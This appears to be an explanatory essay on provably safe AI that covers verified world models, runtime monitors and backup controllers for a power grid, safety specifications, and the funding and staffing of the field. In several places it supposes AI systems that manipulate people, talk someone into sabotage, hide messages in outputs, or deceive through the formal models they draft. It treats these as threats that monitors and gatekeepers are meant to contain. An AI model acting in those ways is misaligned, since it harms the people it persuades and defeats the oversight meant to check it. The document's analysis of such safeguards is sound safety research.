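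Ammann would also limit how long a period each guarantee has to cover. Suppose the small grid's forecast is accurate to within 40 MW over five minutes, and its error grows with the square root of time. Over an hour, the error could reach about 139 MW. The operator can't prove any order safe once the error passes 75 MW, so it could verify a five-minute order but not an hourly one.

A short guarantee is useful only if there is something safe to do when it expires. In one design Ammann describes, the AI runs the system only while the verifier can show that a more cautious backup controller could still recover it over the next couple of steps. The verifier never has to prove that the AI would be safe indefinitely, but it needs a good model of what the backup can do.

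### If the guarantee is real, why monitor it?

As a further safeguard, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares the real system with the model and hands control to the backup when the two differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic engineer who called formal verification overrated, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He also finds it absurd to claim that anyone can build sound models of the relevant systems with bounds narrow enough to be useful.

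Using a monitor means admitting that the model may be wrong, but the guarantee was always conditional on the model, so it makes sense to check that condition. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives two ways a verified program can still act unsafely: the state it observes may be wrong, or an action may not have its modelled effect. For example, a circuit breaker might stay closed after an order to open.

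The small grid shows what a monitor adds. The AI has ordered 900 MW, and the alarm sounds if northern demand falls to 520 MW. At that point, 380 MW is flowing south, 20 MW below the limit. If the backup needs two minutes to reduce generation, the line stays safe as long as demand falls by no more than 10 MW a minute. Without the monitor, the operator had to assume demand would not fall below 500 MW during the period. With the monitor, the operator has to assume only that demand can't fall faster than 10 MW a minute and that the meter and backup work. These assumptions could also be wrong, but they are probably easier to defend.

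In the earlier example, a model with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong at each step gave a lower bound on safety of about 42% over thirty days. If the monitor and backup dealt with 99 of every 100 model errors in time, the bound would rise to about 99%. But the 99-in-100 figure would have to come from testing, unless somebody had a second model of how the first one fails. The result would combine a proof with an ordinary engineering estimate, which is close to what Hatfield-Dodds recommends.

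A monitor also has to detect the problem while the backup controller can still fix it. That is plausible for an overloaded power line, which takes time to heat up. It is much less plausible for an AI that has already talked someone into sabotage, because no meter can detect the person's new belief and the backup controller can't reverse it.

### What spending reduces

Data is one of the easier things to buy. Suppose the operator wants to confirm that demand leaves its assumed range in no more than one period in 10,000. After n independent periods without an exception, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would need 30,000 five-minute periods, or 104 days. To confirm a rate of one in a million, it would need more than 28 years.

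A supplier with a hundred similar grids could collect the same number of periods in 104 days, so a successful business would learn faster than a research team with one pilot. But that holds only if the grids fail independently, because a heatwave that hits all of them at once is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

| Difficulty | What more money buys | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured conditions | Sensors and better forecasts | Faulty readings |
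| Rare events | More sites, longer records and simulation | Events that affect every site, or have never happened |
| Knowledge held by experts | Interviews and time to write models | Things no expert knows |
| Loose bounds | Computing power and better tools | Too many combinations to check |
| Missing science | Experiments | No known date or price for the discovery |
| Chaotic dynamics | Slightly longer forecasts | Errors that keep growing exponentially |
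| Human psychology | Good averages for large groups | What one person will do |
| Adversaries | Deeper models and hired attackers | Attacks nobody has thought of |

The first four difficulties are familiar but expensive to address. For example, more money would presumably have let the start-up HASH interview more people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

Spending does much less to improve forecasts of chaotic systems. If a forecasting error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications excluded chaotic systems and unsolved science, so infrastructure customers may rarely pay for work on either.

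Adversaries create a different problem, because they look for whatever a model leaves out. In Omohundro's example, an engineer's model may describe normal steel beams very well and still fail if an attacker has interfered with their manufacture. In computers, an attack called Rowhammer accesses memory in patterns that flip bits in neighbouring rows, and a model that treats memory as pure logic doesn't allow for this. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetic behaviour. Money could pay for that model, but an attacker could still defeat it by using a single effect it leaves out.

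Safety systems can sometimes avoid the hard modelling. For machines that make DNA, Omohundro proposes a gatekeeper that allows only sequences on a list approved by, for example, a biosafety board. The gatekeeper needs no model of the human body, although the board still has to decide which sequences to list.

### A power grid and a persuasive AI

Electricity demand also depends on human behaviour, but mostly that of large groups. Suppose a million households each use 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and make their decisions independently. Their total demand averages 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of only 1 MW. The operator can predict the total to within a fraction of a percent without knowing what any one household will do.

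This model is reliable only while households decide separately, and an AI that talks to people could coordinate them. If it persuaded 100,000 households to each switch on a 2 kW heater at the same moment, demand would jump by 200 MW, or 200 standard deviations.

If the AI is trying to persuade one particular person, the model can't rely on averages across people. A sound model would have to include every reaction the person might have to a message, and psychologists can rule out very few reactions with certainty. The gatekeeper would therefore have to block almost every conversation. More data on the person might improve a prediction, but a proof also has to cover reactions that don't appear in the data.

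Ammann accepts much of this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or problems where individual differences matter and don't average out. But she also intends it for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can exploit human psychology. Critics asked how anyone could build a sound model of psychology for such a system.

Her approach would try to make that model unnecessary by restricting what the AI can output. If the verifier proves that an answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which leaves it no room to hide a message. One critic, who had studied program synthesis, asked how much economically valuable work would fit that restriction. A grid controller might come close, since it outputs a few numbers within narrow limits, but an AI that writes reports or negotiates contracts would not.

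### Can AI write the models?

Ammann expects AI to make formal modelling much faster. It could draft parts of a model, suggest changes and look for counterexamples that reveal what the experts forgot. She still wants people to audit the result, because full automation could pass on an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception.

Researchers have begun to build tools of this kind. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a growing practice in which a language model writes a program that serves as the world model. One system turns the written rules of a game into a Python program that a planner can use. People can inspect and rerun such a program, which they can't easily do with predictions made inside a neural network. A game is the easiest case, though, because its written rules completely describe how it works.

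Computer systems are harder to model, and physical systems are harder still. *SysMoBench* (2025) presents what it calls the first framework for evaluating AI on formal models of real-world systems, but all the systems are software. The review *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026) covers several attempts to produce formal models from plain-language descriptions. In one set of experiments, GPT-4, released in 2023, never wrote a formal model that compiled on the first attempt. In another project, many of the models compiled but failed some of their requirements until the AI used counterexamples to correct the models.

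A model can also be wrong in ways that no compiler detects. In *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026), an AI translates the code of a blockchain system into a formal model, and an automatic solver checks whether the model has the required properties. If the AI leaves out one branch of the code, the model can be unsound, and a successful check is then little evidence that the code has those properties.

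This is why cheap AI attempts are worth less for models than for proofs. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof, but no program can check a model against the whole real world. If an AI left heatwaves out of its model of the small grid, the model would compile, and the proofs based on it would pass. Repeated correction could even cause this mistake, since deleting heatwaves is an easy way to satisfy a requirement that had failed. An engineer can compare a model of software with the original code, but for a grid, someone has to compare the model with measurements or remember what happened in the last hot summer.

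Other researchers want to measure a model's error and build it into the proof. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version together, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error that simplifying introduced. If the operator of the small grid knew that its demand model was never wrong by more than 15 MW, it could widen the range from 520–600 MW to 505–615 MW and still prove that any order between 865 and 905 MW is safe. But the model's error may be larger under new conditions than under the past conditions in which it was measured.

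*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends verifying the simpler parts around a large AI model, such as symbolic world models and guardrails, because verifying the whole AI is too difficult. Both papers set out research agendas, so they are better evidence that researchers are interested in the approach than that it works. AI will probably reduce the expert hours needed to draft a world model before it reduces the work of checking whether the model is accurate.

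### The unpickable lock

A mechanical lock is a much smaller modelling problem than a power grid. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro listed a provably unpickable lock among projects that could advance the field. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when a lockpicker tested it. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

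Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has made at least three consistent copies of a lock with a formally verified design that allows at least a thousand different secure keys and a proof that rules out mechanical picking. If such a lock exists, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If no credible expert tries, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity.

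Lockpickers are good at finding physical effects that a designer has overlooked or underestimated. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes an attack on a supposedly unpickable lock that had no formal proof. Its designer had added a plastic pin to prevent impressioning, in which an attacker gently turns a blank key and files it wherever the lock's pins leave marks. The attacker used impressioning anyway and opened the lock after more than an hour of filing. A useful proof would have had to cover the marks that pins leave on brass. Omohundro would separate the part of a lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that the part an attacker can reach reveals nothing about the correct key. That would also leave less physics to model.

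At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even with about a 9% chance of winning, ignoring a draw. By April 2025, he had put his chance below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project linking software with physical engineering to start within six months, but none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a qualifying design, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win.

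A win for Hatfield-Dodds would reveal little about whether such a lock is possible, because he wins whether a project fails or nobody starts one. He had offered to discuss making the bet conditional on a registered attempt, which would have been a better test of the difficulty.

A lack of money is also hard to blame. Two engineers working for two years would cost $800,000 at the $200,000 per person-year assumed for seL4, a small fraction of ARIA's £59m. If money were the main shortage, we would expect a cheap project like this to start before an expensive one. But ARIA wanted applications worth billions of pounds, which a lock might not be, and the field had few other funders. Goldhaber didn't mention a rejected proposal from a capable team, which would be good evidence of a funding shortage, or a failed prototype, which would be good evidence that the project is difficult.

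Hatfield-Dodds had also called the whole approach vaporware. Goldhaber thought this was unfair to a field whose main paper was less than a year old, and said the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests. ARIA has since cancelled the next phase of its work on physical systems, so some of those projects may end before anyone finds out whether their models were good enough.

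## Can money buy a correct safety specification?

Even a perfect model of a power grid would not determine which outcomes the operator should prevent. Somebody has to decide that and state it mathematically, and the proof will not correct a mistake in that statement. How much of this work a funder can buy depends on whether people already know what they want, disagree about it, or lack the concepts to define it.

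### A promise about frequency

European grids run at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand, and a large deviation can damage equipment or cause a blackout. A specification for an AI that controls the generators might be:

if A holds at t₀, then P(49.8 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.2 for every t from t₀ to t₀ + 300 seconds) ≥ 0.99999.

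The numbers are invented, but the form follows Dalrymple. He wanted certificates for statements that, if one condition holds at the start, the probability of another condition later on is within a given range. The terms mean the following:

- A is the precondition, the state in which the promise applies. It could be that the frequency starts between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz, the generators have enough spare capacity and the meters work.
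- f(t) is the frequency at time t. It can differ slightly from place to place during a disturbance, so the specification has to state where the operator measures it.
- The range from 49.8 to 50.2 Hz is the acceptable band.
- "For every t" rules out even a brief excursion. A promise about the frequency after exactly five minutes would allow a dangerous dip in the middle.
- P is the probability over whatever the model treats as random, such as demand and breakdowns. Where the model has only a range of possibilities, the promise must hold for the worst of them.
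- 0.99999 sets the risk the operator accepts. A year has 105,120 five-minute periods, so this allows about one failure a year.

Engineers could dispute every number here, but they would know what each one meant, and a meter could show whether the frequency had left the band.

The specification still has flaws. The AI could keep its promise by blacking out a suburb, just as it could meet the flow limit on the small grid by disconnecting customers. The promise also lapses whenever A is false. If the AI ends one period at 50.15 Hz, A is false when the next period starts, and the AI can then do anything without violating the specification. An engineer could fix these flaws by limiting disconnections and requiring A to hold at the end of each period, but only after noticing them.

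### Injuries that would not have happened anyway

Frequency is a proxy for things people care about more, such as not getting hurt. Dalrymple therefore proposed a more direct form of specification, which limits the probability of the AI harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this comparison. One way to write it is:

P(injury if the AI acts, and no injury if it does nothing) ≤ δ.

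Here "injury" is a predicate, a test that each possible state of the model either passes or fails, and δ is the accepted risk. Nobody can observe the future both with and without the AI's orders, so the probability has to come from running a causal model both ways, with the same weather and breakdowns each time.

Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely futures, and a particular person gets hurt in ten of them if the AI does nothing. The AI prevents seven of these injuries but causes three new ones, leaving six. The person is safer overall, but the AI's probability of causing counterfactual harm is three in 100,000. If δ were two in 100,000, the gatekeeper would block the AI. Anyone who adopts this formula is therefore siding with people who think causing an injury is morally worse than failing to prevent one, over those who would object that blocking the AI leads to injuries in four more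 futures.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. It could mean that nobody controls the generators, in which case the grid would soon fail. Suppose a patient on a home ventilator would die in 90% of those futures, and the AI's order would kill her in 5% of futures, independently of whether she would have died anyway. She would otherwise have survived in only 10% of the cases where the order kills her, so the measured probability of counterfactual harm is 0.5%. But if "doing nothing" means keeping the previous, human-run system, under which she would almost certainly survive, the probability is close to 5%, about ten times higher.

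### From injury to manipulation

If we adapt the formula to an AI that talks to people by replacing only "injury" with "manipulation", almost every term becomes harder to agree on.

| Part of the specification | Injury caused by a grid controller | Manipulation by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | A doctor can usually examine the person | People disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins |
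| Doing nothing | The previous way of running the grid | Silence, a search engine or advice from a friend |
| Time limit | Most injuries appear quickly | A changed belief may matter years later |
| Accepted risk | Other safety rules offer precedents | It is unclear whether to count messages, people or decisions |
| Evidence | Medical records | A person who has fallen for manipulation may deny it |

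The predicate is the hardest part to define. If manipulation means changing someone's beliefs, the specification forbids teaching. If it means changing beliefs with false statements, the AI can still mislead people with carefully selected true ones. A better definition might be influence that the person would object to if they understood it. But then the model has to predict what the person would think on reflection, and an AI that could change the person's values might also change whether they would object.

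Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, raised a similar problem in a 2012 essay, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* He imagined building an impregnable fortress around himself, then having an AI talk him out of his own goals with an extremely convincing but wrong argument. He asked whether his property rights would still be secure. Dai saw no way to define "subverted", for a person or an AI, without referring to their goals. He concluded that solving security in full generality is about as hard as making an AI that wants what people want.

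When a definition is missing, another AI can make the judgement instead. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda for making AI agents more reliable, would allow specifications to include predicates written in ordinary language. A second model could then judge, for example, whether a message was manipulative. This would give the gatekeeper something to check, but its certificate would be about the second model's verdicts, and people would still have to decide whether those verdicts were right.

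### Why a proof can't check what people meant

A proof relates one piece of mathematics to another, so it cannot show that a specification matches what people meant, which is not mathematical. If people write down their intent formally to compare it with the specification, they produce a second specification. They can prove that the two agree, but both may contain the same mistake.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. A programmer could specify either behavior and prove that a program meets it. Only the user knows which one they wanted, so Lahiri considers validating specifications the central bottleneck. He also notes that verification tools go unused when there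 is no specification to check against.

Trying to prove something can still reveal a bad specification, as the seL4 team found. *BesFS* (2018), a verified file system, had a rule that the current position in a file must be less than the file's length. A new file has length zero and its only valid position is zero, so the rule excluded every new file. Its developers discovered the error when they couldn't prove certain other statements.

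They found the mistake because it conflicted with something else they had written. A proof attempt can expose a contradiction like that, but it won't reveal a requirement that everyone forgot. The frequency specification that allows the AI to black out a suburb doesn't conflict with anything, so a proof attempt wouldn't expose the problem.

### Failures in verified systems

The best-known study of what goes wrong after verification is *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017). It covers three systems that let several computers work together on shared data. Each had a machine-checked proof, and they ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code. The study found 16 bugs:

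- Two were in the specifications.
- By far the largest group came from wrong assumptions about components that the verified code interacted with. These bugs appeared in interface code that was typically only a few hundred lines long.
- Others were in the verification tools, which could report that a program had passed when it hadn't.

The specification of the IronFleet system did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once. Clients often resend a request when they receive no reply, so a bank that relied on such a specification could make the same payment twice without violating it. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT course notes, warns that a specification may promise too little or too much.

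Specification errors may be more common in AI safety than the two bugs out of 16 suggest. These specifications were for computer systems whose correct behaviour experts had studied for years, so they should have been easier to write than a definition of harm. The largest group of bugs also came from statements that nobody had proved, but those statements were about how the surrounding software behaved rather than what users wanted, so these bugs belong more to the model gap than to the specification gap.

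*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026), about a well-known method for getting computers to agree, adds that Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in formal specifications and proofs rather than in the original descriptions of the protocols. This understates how many of the bugs were at the interfaces, but it suggests that people had understood the protocols correctly and made their mistakes while turning them into verified software. A funder can pay for more reviewers and more testing, which can find mistakes of that kind.

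### Testing a specification

Lahiri proposes two measures of a specification's quality. A specification is sound if it accepts correct results, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Researchers can estimate both before anyone writes the program, using examples of correct results and altered versions of them.

In one case, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element repeat. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies both requirements whatever the lists contain.

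Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct result is 2, 3. We can test the specification on four wrong results:

| Wrong result | Original specification | With the missing requirement added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |

The original specification rejects two of the four wrong results. It rejects all four if it also requires every shared element to appear. Neither version settles whether 3, 2 is acceptable, because that depends on whether the user cares about order.

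Across the full evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent. The human reviewers had missed all five. Lahiri developed these checks himself, and most of his reported results are for small, self-contained functions.

Users can also help to correct a specification without reading any mathematics. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which result is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. If the user answers no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a few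 well-chosen questions can help users judge code much more accurately.

For larger software, money can buy a wider search for counterexamples. In *Specula* (2026), an AI writes formal specifications of existing systems, and a program called a model checker searches for sequences of events that violate them. This process found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. The researchers reported 89 of the bugs, and developers had confirmed 68. The researchers expected the latest version to find more but couldn't afford to rerun it on every system, so a larger budget would probably have uncovered more bugs.

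*FM-Agent* (2026) reports another 522 new bugs, including 339 in one compiler. Simply asking an AI whether the code met its specification found only 57 bugs in that compiler. Reasoning through the code step by step seems to account for much of the difference.

These tools look for mismatches between a program and its specification. When they find one, somebody has to decide which is wrong. The tools are less useful when both contain the same mistake, which could easily happen if an AI infers the specification from the program's code. For example, if a bug in a grid controller's software cuts off power to suburbs, an AI might infer that the cutoffs are intended and include them in the specification.

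### Asking for less

Ammann accepts that nobody can write down everything people value, but she thinks guaranteed-safe AI can work with a much less complete specification. The specification can list only the states the system must never enter. For a power grid, these might include a frequency outside the allowed range, an overloaded line and a hospital without power. Operators can separately set goals, such as low cost, which the AI must meet without entering any of the forbidden states.

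This helps when people can recognise danger more easily than they can define a good outcome. They can also forbid states they are unsure about, although that makes the AI less useful. Hatfield-Dodds suggested the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes but still allows the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene editing and biosecurity. The exercise shows how much usefulness can be lost, because dangerous and protective research may use the same equipment and many of the same steps, and a simple list of forbidden states could easily block both.

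The specification can also cover less in Ammann's design with a backup controller, because the verifier checks only that the backup can recover the system. Suppose the grid's frequency must stay above 49.8 Hz and can't fall faster than 0.05 Hz per second, and the backup needs two seconds to stop a fall. The frequency could drop by 0.1 Hz in that time, so the backup can recover the grid from any frequency above 49.9 Hz.

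If the verifier checks the grid every second, it can let the AI continue whenever the frequency is at least 49.95 Hz. Even if the AI makes the worst possible decision, the frequency will still be at least 49.9 Hz at the next check, and the backup can take over.

This makes verification much easier, but engineers still need the 49.8 Hz limit to work out which states the backup can recover from. If they forgot to forbid blackouts in the suburbs, the backup might cause one. Like monitoring, the method depends on harm staying reversible long enough to act, so it works better for power lines than for persuasion.

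Ammann also argues that the specification gap affects most approaches to AI safety, and that formal specifications at least let people see what they are relying on. She contrasts them with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, because it is unclear how those principles translate into behaviour. With a formal specification, a regulator can find the clause that permits an outage and ask the operator to change it. A shared record of every version would also show who changed a clause and when.

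But openness only helps if people read the specification carefully and understand it. The experts who approved GPT-4's specification could see every line and still missed the empty list. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann expects this problem to grow, because trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over more of the proof work. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, so that they don't have to study the mathematics unaided.

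### When people know what they want

Money is most useful when somebody already knows the requirements but hasn't written them down. An experienced grid engineer may know that a certain hospital has an unreliable generator, or that two substations must never be offline together. A larger budget can pay for interviews, formal drafts, simulations and tools that help draw out this knowledge. Ammann includes cases where the knowledge is tacit or spread across several organisations. These will take longer, but funding should still help.

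Adding reviewers has diminishing returns. Suppose 10% of the errors in a specification are of a kind that no available reviewer would recognise, and each reviewer finds half of the detectable errors that remain. About 13% of the original errors are left after five reviewers, and about 10% after ten. A funder would then do better to hire a different kind of reviewer, such as a hospital manager or a professional attacker, than another grid engineer.

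### When people disagree

The people affected by an AI may all know what they want and still want different things, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. Dalrymple planned to fund two to four social science teams to develop ways for different groups to deliberate about these questions. He also suggested bargaining formulas, but Ammann still lists the problem as open.

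A small example shows why a formula may not end the argument. Two districts have to split ten hours of power cuts a year. If they can't agree, poor coordination will leave each with eight hours. One district has a hospital, so an hour without power does ten times as much damage there.

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from game theory, is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. If the hospital district has x hours of cuts, it gains 8 − x hours of power and the other district gains x − 2. The product (8 − x)(x − 2) is largest when x = 5, so each district gets five hours of cuts. Counting the hospital district's gains as ten times larger multiplies every product by ten and leaves the answer unchanged. But if the aim is to minimise total damage without leaving either district worse off than with no agreement, the hospital district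 gets two hours of cuts and the other gets eight.

More research could measure the damage more accurately, but it wouldn't tell the districts which formula to use. Money can pay for public meetings, independent experts and the time of people who couldn't otherwise take part, which may make a decision more legitimate. It can sometimes remove the conflict altogether. If the funder buys the hospital a large battery, the districts have much less to argue about. But no similar purchase can remove a disagreement about whether an AI should ever be allowed to cause one injury to prevent two.

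### When nobody has the definition

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people could model physical, digital and even social systems precisely and define exact limits on what AI may do. In August 2024, Dai questioned whether the current philosophical understanding of values and agency was good enough to formalise social systems and the properties people want them to have. He didn't think philosophers were making progress quickly enough.

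His doubts came partly from cryptography. Cryptographers had often proved a system secure, then found that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "security" badly. For example, a definition may require that an eavesdropper can't work out the contents of an encrypted message. A system can meet that definition and still fail against an attacker who alters messages and watches how the recipient's computer responds. Researchers then have to add this attacker to the definition and write new proofs. Dai, who has published an attack on a protocol for secure remote login, said it had taken decades to refine concepts that seemed much simpler than the ones needed for AI safety.

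More money can't easily speed up this process, because researchers must learn what is wrong with one definition before they can propose the next. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good definition takes seven rounds of proposal, attack and repair, each lasting three years. If doubling the number of researchers cut each round to two years, the work would still take 14 years, down from 21. AI might speed up the search for attacks considerably, but it would need some way to recognise an attack on a concept that people can't yet define.

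Cryptography is also an encouraging precedent, since its definitions eventually became good enough to build on. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes using AI-written proofs to produce a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. This is possible partly because cryptographers have already defined what a secure message is. However, a proof about the app wouldn't cover cases where an AI manipulates a user into forwarding the message.

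Some specifications are also easier to write than a definition of security. Dai suggested that proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often because correctness is easier to define and test. A frequency limit for a power grid looks much more like the correctness of an ordinary algorithm. Manipulation has more in common with security, but researchers don't have decades of failed definitions of it to learn from.

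Omohundro replied that society didn't have to answer all the philosophical questions at once. It could begin with precise rules for mechanisms such as voting and prediction markets, and prove that software follows them. Dai thought this was more feasible but much less ambitious, because it wouldn't address AI-made bioweapons or his example of the convincing but wrong argument. Counting votes correctly also provides little protection if an AI has manipulated the voters.

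Funding could still help, despite Dai's argument. He mentioned using AI to automate philosophy as a possible solution, which he considered hard but also "extremely neglected". In a neglected field, a few more salaries could make a large difference, even if nobody can promise a definition by a certain date. But funders may not recognise what they would be paying for. In November 2025, Dai published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a list of his attempts to explain overlooked problems in AI risk more clearly, and named funders among those who might still need a clearer explanation.

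## Is the shortage people, time or willing users?

Even if everyone accepts a definition of safety, it is no use until someone applies it to a particular power grid and an operator agrees to install the result. If too few people have the skills to apply it, more funding may mostly raise their pay. Some of the work may also take years regardless of funding, and operators may not want the result.

### Too few specialists

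Verifying an AI that runs a power grid takes knowledge of formal methods, machine learning and power engineering. Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who know all three. According to one estimate from 2025, about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. Most of them probably use methods other than proof. A team can pool its members' skills, so the field may not need many people who know all three fields. But a team could still miss that its model of the grid leaves out heatwaves if its proof engineers don't think to check for them and its power engineers can't read the model.

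When skilled people are scarce, a new grant may only move them from one project to another at higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found evidence of this in US wage data. Salaries made up most research spending, and higher pay did little to increase the number of scientists, so a significant part of any increase in government funding went into higher wages. The effect was particularly large for specialists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high.

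How much a larger budget achieves depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage increase in researchers for each 1% increase in pay. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on salaries. The budget is then pay multiplied by the number of researchers, and the number of researchers is proportional to pay raised to the power ε. If the budget doubles:

researchers grow by a factor of 2^(ε/(1+ε)), and pay by a factor of 2^(1/(1+ε)).

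*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) estimated a similar elasticity from US patent applications. When the average market value of patents in a field rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents there rose by only 0.14%. The table uses the paper's estimates to show what doubling the budget would do.

| Elasticity | Source of the estimate | Increase in researchers | Increase in pay |
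|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | All fields, 1996–2019 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.14 | All fields, 1970–2019 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.30 | Top of the range over ten-year periods | 17% | 70% |
| 2.27 | Electronic circuitry, the most responsive field | 62% | 24% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic for provable safety. The value of a patent is only a rough guide to an inventor's pay, and a very small field can recruit from much larger ones nearby. Also, the US defence budget was large enough to affect whole professions, while ARIA's £59m is far too little to change the pay of machine-learning engineers in general, though it could easily raise the pay of a few dozen people who know how to write a formal model of a grid.

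Other employers also affect what a grant can buy. *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column about Goolsbee's work, quotes his example of computer manufacturers that have to pay their engineers more because government projects are hiring too. In AI, it is probably private companies that raise the pay of people a grant-funded team wants to hire. ARIA seems to have expected recruitment to be difficult, since it wanted its £18m machine-learning organisation to have a "credible ability to source world-class talent" and asked for a recruiting plan.

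### Paying scientists to change direction

Recruiting from neighbouring fields is expensive too. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists respond when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, sets money aside for a narrow topic. He compared each scientist's earlier papers with the topic, then looked at who applied and how much money was available.

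Myers found that persuading a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which is a small change, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. In one of his examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually similar next project. A DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be about as different as the average scientist's next project. It would take the fourfold increase to move the scientist from the dengue project to the DNA vaccine project.

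*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a general audience, estimates that a 30% change in a scientist's research direction would take roughly $4m in expected funding. The NIH usually set aside only $2m to $3m for a whole topic. Scientists who won these grants moved towards the topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. A topic's closeness to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for closeness had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

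It's unclear how well this applies to provable safety. A biologist who changes direction may need new equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000, but a logician needs very little equipment. Some researchers also want to work on AI safety for its own sake and would move for less money. But a logician who has spent ten years verifying compilers would have to learn how a power grid behaves, which looks like a bigger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another.

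Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for high switching costs. He knew of no grant that paid scientists just to change their laboratory's focus, with no research expected in return. At the $200,000 per person-year assumed for seL4, $4m would pay for 20 people to spend a year learning power engineering. That might be a good use of money for a field that needs people with an unusual mixture of skills.

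### Training takes longer than a grant

The alternative to recruiting specialists is to train more of them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, framed the choice as subsidising either the supply of scientists or the demand for them. A project grant increases demand straight away, whereas a PhD studentship increases supply only after several years, when the jobs may have gone.

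This happened in American medicine after the NIH budget rose from about $14bn to $27bn between 1998 and 2003, a 66% increase once adjusted for the rising cost of research. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen, Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) reports that publications kept growing at about the old rate. The budget then lost 6.6% of its real value between 2004 and 2007. The NIH cut the number of lead researchers on its own staff by 9%, and many of the young scientists who had trained during the boom found too few posts.

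Freeman and Van Reenen think gradual growth would have been better, although they admit this is hard to prove. They argue that costs rise faster than the rate of expansion. Suppose hiring and training cost £1,000 multiplied by the square of the number of people who join in a year. Adding ten people in one year would cost £100,000, while adding five a year for two years would cost £50,000.

Money can therefore ease a shortage of people, but it would probably take five to ten years. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, so someone who started a PhD in 2026 would still be a student when the money ran out. Revenue may be better than grants at keeping specialists, because a company with long contracts could offer a more secure career. That security might also persuade people to retrain. But grants are better suited to training specialists, because a company would have little reason to train more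 people than it needed when they could take their skills to a competitor.

Cheap AI-written proofs would help sooner, but mainly with the shortage of proof engineers.

### Build now or prepare?

In the 2024 post that proposed the unpickable lock, Goldhaber and Omohundro advised researchers to prepare for much better AI tools instead of putting large efforts into systems built with the tools of the day. They suggested that a software team might spend a year building a system that used AI to control an industrial process safely, and that two years later an AI might produce a verified version from a specification in an afternoon.

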